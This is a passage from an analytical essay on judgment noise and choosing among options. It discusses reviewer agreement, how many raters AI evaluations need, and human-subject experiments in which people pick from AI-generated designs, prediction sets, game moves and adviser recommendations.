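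None of this shows which committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers by their number of references. They compared scores with later citations and found no correlation among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among rejected papers (0.22). Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which by itself weakens a correlation. Still, the pattern resembles that of the selector who easily rejects the worst picture but struggles to choose among the good ones.

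*APRES* (2026) found that committees of language-model reviewers disagreed less often than the NeurIPS committees, and least when the models came from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Related models probably share many errors. If so, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and adding a third related model helps little.

### Asking the same person twice

Someone working alone can still average two of their own judgments. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants then had to guess again without warning, some immediately and others three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Guessing again immediately gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of asking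 a second person, and guessing again after three weeks gave roughly a third.

If two people's errors are independent, those fractions mean that about 90% of the variance in a person's error carried over to an immediate second guess, and about two thirds carried over to a guess made three weeks later. For a selector whose total error equals the spread, an immediate second look would raise r from 0.71 to 0.72, a second look three weeks later would raise it to 0.74, and a second person would raise it to 0.82.

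The questions had factual answers, so this comparison may underestimate how much a person gains from judging a poster a second time. When people choose for themselves, part of what stays the same each time they judge is their taste, which they should keep.

### How many raters an AI comparison needs

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that developers commonly collect three to five ratings per item. Whether that is enough depends on whether the ratings are used to choose one output or to compare two systems.

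Adding raters is the main way to reduce noise when choosing one output from a fixed set. In Lv and colleagues' study of research reports, agreement among the experts implied an r of 0.79 for one expert. If the experts shared no bias, averaging three experts' ratings would raise r to 0.91, five to 0.94 and ten to 0.97, so adding experts beyond five would help little.

When comparing two systems, it is usually better to rate new prompts than to rate the same ones again. Suppose one system's advantage varies between prompts with variance P, and raters' errors have variance J. With N prompts and K raters on each, the variance of the estimated average advantage is P/N + J/(N × K). If the total number of ratings, N × K, is fixed, the second term doesn't change and the first is smallest with one rater per prompt. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found much the same in a crowdsourced study of explanations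 for what individual units in a neural network respond to. One or two raters per input gave the lowest error for most budgets, and the researchers chose two raters per input and 90 inputs per unit.

Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate how many votes the full study needs. In his example, 56% of 50 pilot votes favour one model, which implies a total of about 731. A pilot this small is unreliable, because if the two models were equally good, that model would still get at least 56% of the votes about a quarter of the time.

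Pandita and colleagues reach much higher numbers of raters per item. They resampled real ratings, including a set in which the same 123 people judged the safety of 350 conversations, and looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could reliably distinguish two simulated models. On a measure that compares average ratings item by item, the design with the fewest total ratings for that set used 40 raters per conversation, or 100 once the simulation accounted for each person rating many items. For a set of social media comments, the numbers were 9 and 20. Accounting for this raises the numbers because a lenient rater is lenient on every item, so a thousand ratings from ten people contain less information than a thousand from a thousand people.

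The results differ from the one-rater result mostly because the goals differ. Measuring how opinion is distributed on each item takes many opinions per item. When Pandita and colleagues instead scored the models by whether they matched the most common answer, one rater per comment was enough.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends at least three human raters when testing whether an AI judge can replace people, because with two the test only shows which rater the AI resembles more. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items, since models that passed with 300 usually also passed with about 100.

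### Whose taste a panel selects for

Pooling removes personal taste along with noise, which suits choosing a client's logo but not a poster for one's own wall. For the earlier group of judges, whose impressions are 60% common quality, 20% taste and 20% noise, pooling removes the taste share as well as the noise share.

| Who judges | r when choosing for the public | r when choosing for oneself |
|---|---|---|
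| The person, once | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Three other people | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Nine other people | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited other people | 1.00 | 0.87 |

When the poster is for their own wall, no number of strangers can match this person's single look. The result reverses if taste matters less and noise more. With 10% taste and 30% noise, the person's own r is 0.84 and nine strangers reach 0.89. The person does best by combining their own impression with the strangers' judgments. In the first group, someone who gives equal weight to their own impression and a very large panel's average reaches 0.94, because the panel supplies the common quality and the difference between the two partly reflects the person's taste.

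A panel can also give a stable average judgment when its members disagree. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) asked 80 people whether questions to a chatbot called for an answer based on opinion or values. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Each question received about 16 answers, and the Spearman–Brown formula suggests that averaging that many gives a reliability of roughly 0.8. Another 16 people would therefore produce much the same averages, although many individuals would disagree with them.

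Forcing judges to agree can make the standard worse. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who wrote strict rules for classifying violence on television. The labels were consistent, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Averaging judgments may also harm unusual work. Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing the subjective element from reviewing, because errors that vary between committees give an unpopular kind of paper another chance with another committee. A large panel that shares a dislike of that kind of paper will reject it every time. Similarly, if a company pools thousands of votes to choose its chatbot's style of answer, users who wanted another style could end up never seeing it.

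## Experiments in which people choose among AI-supplied options

Most of the evidence on set size and variety comes from choices among snacks, jams, gambles and sums. A smaller group of experiments uses drones, posters, photo labels, game moves and films that an AI system supplied or that were made to resemble AI-supplied options. None of these experiments tests choices among drafts of text or versions of code.

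The experiments variously measure accuracy, taste, autonomy and diversity. Accuracy is how often people pick the option that an outside standard marks as right or best, and it is the closest of the four to selection gain. Taste is what people like, with no outside standard. Autonomy is how free people say they feel to decide. Diversity is how varied a collection of picks is, regardless of their quality.

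### Picking a drone from two, eight or sixteen

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 college students, 29 of them drone hobbyists and 127 taking an engineering course, to choose the best of several AI-generated drone designs. Each student worked on three problems, which offered 2, 8 and 16 designs, and saw every problem three times, once with interactive 3D pictures, once with tables and charts of performance data, and once with both. Xu and colleagues tested each design in a flight simulator and ranked the designs by hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost, weighted equally.

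The table shows how often people picked the top-ranked design.

| Designs | Random pick | Pictures | Data | Both | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% | 57.1% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% | 22.1% |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/160, so they seem to come from 160 responses per cell, four more than the number of participants.

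Combined accuracy fell from 57% with two designs to 22% with sixteen, and Xu and colleagues suggest that large numbers of designs overwhelm people. But the chance of picking the best design at random fell much faster. People picked it 1.1 times as often as chance would predict with two designs, 2.1 times with eight and 3.5 times with sixteen. Accuracy can also fall without any change in judgment. In Luce's model, a selector who finds the best design three times as attractive as each of the others will pick it 75% of the time from two designs, 30% from eight and 17% from sixteen.

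Each set size was also a different problem with different drones, so the effect of the number of designs can't be separated from the effect of the problem's difficulty. The two-design problem was easy for anyone who could read the data, because the better drone hovered twice as long, lifted nearly twice as much and cost $187 less. About half of the engineering students got the sixteen-design problem before the eight-design one, and this made no detectable difference, so the order is unlikely to explain the results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that set size was not a main variable in their experiment.

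Counting only picks of the single best design also treats a near miss as a complete failure. The paper lists each design's hover time and how often people picked it, which is enough to calculate a partial selection gain. The next table shows the gain in hover time as a share of what a perfect judge of hover time would get.

| Designs | Pictures | Data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −79% | 94% | 28% |
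| 8 | 17% | 64% | 50% |
| 16 | −25% | 69% | 48% |

By this measure, people who saw the data did about as well with sixteen designs as with eight. The same calculation for maximum lift gives 38% and 37% for people who saw only the data. Hover time and lift are only part of the ranking, but people who saw the data showed no sign of worse judgment on either with sixteen designs. For people who saw only pictures, the hover-time result fell from a gain of 17% with eight designs to a loss of 25% with sixteen, though the two problems used different drones.

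### A bias that most of the participants shared

With pictures alone, people picked the best drone far less often than chance. Noisy judgment alone can't explain this, because noise only moves accuracy toward chance. Most people preferred symmetrical drones with all the propellers level with the body, and the best design in each problem broke that pattern. A majority vote of nine of these participants would do even worse, picking the better of the two drones about 0.1% of the time.

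The pictures still influenced people who also had the data. In the two-drone problem, 155 people chose the better drone from the data alone, but 55 of them switched to the more conventional one when the pictures were shown again. Xu and colleagues recommend that tools help designers avoid bias by showing only the data first and adding pictures later. But their own participants saw the data and pictures in that order, and accuracy in this problem fell from 97% to 64%.

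Whether these switches were mistakes is debatable. The instructions warned that the designs might not work in real life and asked people to consider factors that the simulation might have missed. One participant rejected the drone with the best statistics for that reason. But the ranking came entirely from simulated performance and cost, so people who saw only the data had almost everything they needed to reproduce it.

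The ranking also has weaknesses. It counts lift nearly twice, because effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's weight. Xu and colleagues also used the same weights for all three problems, although the requirements differed. They adopted this method after collecting the data, and it no longer showed an irregular difference between the eight-design and sixteen-design problems that had appeared under their earlier method.

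### Varied posters and similar posters

Chen and Jiao tested whether people drift toward the typical design in a set of posters. They made the posters by hand because image generators are hard to control precisely. For each of eight themes, they arranged posters on a scale from very sparse (−3) to very busy (+3). A varied set had two posters at the centre of the scale and one at each of the other six steps. A similar set had four posters at the centre and four one step away.

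Fifty people viewed all sixteen sets, each a grid of eight posters in random positions, and picked their favorite from each set. They chose one of two designated central posters in 56% of the varied sets and 34% of the similar sets, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Chen and Jiao conclude that variety pushes people toward the middle, but they counted only two of the four central posters in each similar set as central picks. If people liked all four equally, 68% of their picks in the similar sets were central, a higher share than in the varied sets. However, half of the posters in a similar set were central, compared with a quarter in a varied set.

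The two main rates fit a simple model in which variety has no effect on judgment. Suppose every central poster has a strength of 1 in Luce's model, a poster one step away has 0.47, and a poster two or three steps away has 0.16. People would then choose one of the two designated posters 56% of the time from the varied sets and 34% from the similar ones. The rates could therefore arise because people generally like moderately busy posters and a varied set gives those posters weaker competition. The fit doesn't show that the model is right, since it has two adjustable numbers and two results to match.

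This experiment measures taste, so it can't show whether the central picks were worse. People gave similar reasons for central and other picks, for example calling 46% of their central picks and 43% of the others "more attractive". Chen and Jiao take this as a sign that the set influenced people without their noticing, but people who simply preferred the central posters would give the same answers.

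In a separate task, people picked the poster that best represented each set. They chose a designated central poster in 66% of the varied sets, only ten percentage points more often than when they picked a favourite. Half the participants did this task before picking favourites, which may have drawn their attention to typical designs.

Chen and Jiao also suggest that more varied outputs may not lead to more varied picks, but their results don't establish this. Every pick from a similar set had to be within one step of the centre, while 44% of picks from varied sets were one to three steps away. The posters chosen from varied sets could therefore have been more diverse overall, even though more of them came from the middle.

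### Restricting people to a short list

An AI system can also remove unlikely options before the person chooses. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* for classification tasks, such as categorizing a photograph, where only one option is right. The system offers a short list of labels, called a prediction set, and the person must choose from it.

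The system builds the list with conformal prediction, a method that controls how often the list contains the right label.

1. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of missing labels, such as 5%, and collects photographs whose labels are known, say 120 of them.
2. For each photograph, the system computes 1 minus the probability that its classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier thought the correct label unlikely.
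3. The system sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position 115, which is 121 × 0.95 rounded up. Suppose this score is 0.9.
4. For a new photograph, the list contains every label with a score of 0.9 or less, meaning every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 10%.

About 95% of lists will then contain the right label if the new photographs resemble the 120. A list may have only one label when the classifier's confidence is high, and it gets longer as that confidence falls.

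The 2022 paper evaluated the idea with a mathematical model of an expert. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested it with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 labels to 1,200 photographs in 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

The experiment is also a better test of set size than the drone study, because Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez showed each photograph with every list the method could produce, so the same photograph came with lists of different lengths. When the list contained the right label, people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on the easiest photographs. This is partly because a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer labels.

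Shorter lists can make people's final answers more accurate while reducing how much their selection adds. People who choose from all sixteen labels and are right 76% of the time beat a random pick by 70 percentage points. If an AI cuts the list to three labels that always include the right one, and people then choose correctly 88% of the time, accuracy rises by 12 points. But a random pick from those three would be right 33% of the time, so the gain from people's selection falls to 55 points.

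### When the right answer is missing

A person who must answer from the list will be wrong whenever the right label isn't on it. If 5% of lists lack the right label, accuracy can't exceed 95%. Lowering that rate makes the lists longer and the choice harder, so the system searches for the rate at which people are most accurate.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the AI's list, with a lenient version, in which an "Other" button let them give any label. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting.

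*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives a reason for the harm done by the "Other" button in the lenient version. People chose a wrong label when the right one was on the list more often than they chose the right label when it was missing. Some of those wrong choices may have come from the list, and the strict version would not have prevented them, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the button's harm.

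An "Other" button can lower accuracy overall if people sometimes use it when the list already contains the right label. Suppose 5% of lists lack the right label and people with the button find the right label in 40% of those cases, which adds 2 percentage points to their accuracy. They lose those 2 points if, in 2.1% of the other cases, they use the button and answer wrongly when they would otherwise have answered correctly.

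The method controls how often the right label is missing across all cases together, and this average can hide serious failures. If a rare disease makes up 3% of cases, a system could leave it off every list and still include the right label 97% of the time. A doctor restricted to the list would never diagnose that disease. In the photograph experiment, every error was equally harmless and the participants were paid online volunteers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for tests with experts such as doctors.

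*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports evidence that people can use prediction sets, and the uncertainty they express, effectively without being forced to. It also criticises an earlier human study whose experimenters hand-picked images to highlight cases where the classifier's top answer was wrong or where their own method gave smaller sets. Those images would make prediction sets look more useful than they are on ordinary images.

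### Restricting moves in a game

People and AI systems achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested whether giving people a short list of options can produce complementarity when each choice affects the next. In their experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. At each step, the system faded out the map tiles it did not allow, and the player selected a burning tile from the rest.

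An AI agent rates every available move, and the system rescales the ratings so that the best move scores 1 and the worst 0. The player can choose any move within a set distance of the best score. If four moves score 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0 and the distance is 0.1, the player can choose between the top two. The options range from only the top-rated move at a distance of 0 to every move at a distance of 1. The system also raises the scores of all moves but the best by a small random amount. This makes the average result change smoothly with the distance, so the designers can find a good setting without testing every value.

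Players with this system did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. If people alone score 100, the AI scores about 127 and players with the system about 130. Letting the AI play by itself would therefore have produced most of the improvement. The players' choices among the permitted moves added only a few points, and part of that small margin may be luck, since the designers look for the best-scoring setting.

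Even a small gain is more than people often add to an AI that is much better than they are. In the model by Donahue and colleagues, a much weaker person who chooses from an accurate algorithm's shortlist lowers the chance of getting the best item. The wildfire system avoids much of this harm by allowing only moves that the AI rates close to the best. This restriction also prevents players from overruling the AI when every permitted move is bad.

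### Feeling in control with one, two, four or six actions

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) measured how restricting people's choices affects their feelings and accuracy. They analysed data from 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as strong wind or a low battery. After a video of each emergency, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one. Depending on their group, one, two, four or all six actions were available, and the rest were greyed out.

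In each of the first nine emergencies, exactly one action saved the drone, and participants could always select it. Participants with one selectable action therefore only had to press it to be right, and they were more accurate and faster than the others. In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, so the accuracy figures exclude it.

Participants rated their autonomy on a seven-point scale, based on how restricted they felt and whether they could decide independently. Ratings were lowest with one action, by a small margin after the first emergency and a larger one later. After the fifth, the average estimated with the paper's statistical model was about 4.1 with one action and between 4.8 and 5.1 with two, four or six. Having a choice made people feel freer, but offering more than two actions did not reliably increase that feeling. People with one action also found the task less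 meaningful than those with two or six did, though not less motivating.

Across all nine emergencies, there was no reliable difference in accuracy between two, four and six actions. The model's coefficients give approximate accuracy at three stages.

| Selectable actions | Random pick | First emergency | Fifth | Ninth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 70% | 62% |
| 4 | 25% | 46% | 57% | 60% |
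| 6 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 61% |

At first, people choosing among six actions were reliably less accurate than people choosing between two, who did no better than chance. By the ninth emergency the gap had disappeared, even though a random pick from six is right only a third as often as a random pick from two.

Restriction may have helped so little because the wrong actions that Faas and colleagues left available were the ones people in an earlier study had picked most often. Removing the others mostly prevented mistakes that few people would have made. Restriction is more useful when it removes tempting bad options, but the system must then be right about which options are bad. This experiment could not test the risk of removing the correct action, because the simulated AI never did so.

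Among participants who could choose from two or more actions, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about 5 percentage points higher accuracy. Feeling free may have helped them concentrate. Accuracy could also have increased their sense of autonomy, because they learned after every emergency whether they had saved the drone, and people who keep saving it probably feel more in charge.

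People may look for other ways to regain control if a system leaves them no choice. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter information into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began altering the information to influence the result. This gave them a sense of control but did not in itself make the loan decisions more accurate.

### One, three or five AI advisers

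A system can also give people more judgments of the same options. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people each made 50 yes-or-no predictions about income, reoffending or dating. They gave a first answer, saw advice with explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were small statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of the cases. The participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

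| Task | One adviser | Three advisers | Result with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (average accuracy) | 70.6% | 73.7% | No reliable gain over one |
| Dating (median accuracy) | 64% | 68% | No reliable gain over one |
| Reoffending | No reliable effect of the number of advisers | | |

Always following one adviser would give 70% accuracy. People with one adviser did barely better than that on the income task and worse on the dating task. If advisers were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. The advisers all learned from the same data and probably shared some errors, which would lower both figures. People also did not always follow the majority.

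Agreement among advisers strongly affected people's answers. In the income task with three advisers, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 90% of the time when all the advisers were right, and 46% when only two were. But when people were right at first and all three advisers were wrong, they kept their own answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed with them. A bias is thus harder to resist when all the advisers share it. When five advisers split three to two, accuracy did not rise reliably above that of people's first answers.

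Tsuchiya and Baba also asked whether people felt they had made the decision on their own initiative. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average rating on the income task was 3.9 with one adviser, 3.1 with three and 4.2 with five. The three-adviser group, which felt least in control, was also the most accurate. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and control. The number of advisers had no reliable effect on this rating in the other two tasks, and with ten questions on each of three tasks, one or two of the 30 comparisons would appear significant by chance.

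### Sorting the options or making the choice

An AI system can also influence a choice by sorting the options. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, had 348 people choose 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, books or podcasts. Some saw the catalogue in random order, some in an order chosen by ChatGPT, and some in an order ChatGPT had personalised for them. Everyone could browse the full catalogue and change their picks.

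The researchers measured how unusual each person's picks were, how evenly they were spread across subjects, and how much the chosen items differed from one another, based on embeddings (numerical representations of the items). The order made no reliable difference to these measures, except that unusualness differed slightly between the random and personalised orders. Order could still have affected what people picked, because two lists of films can be equally varied and have no film in common. The measures also don't show whether people liked their picks.

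The picks changed much more when an AI agent made them. A generic agent chose items that were 2.2 standard deviations more popular than those people chose. An agent that knew about the person's earlier ChatGPT conversations chose less popular items than the person had, but its picks ranged less widely than the generic agent's.
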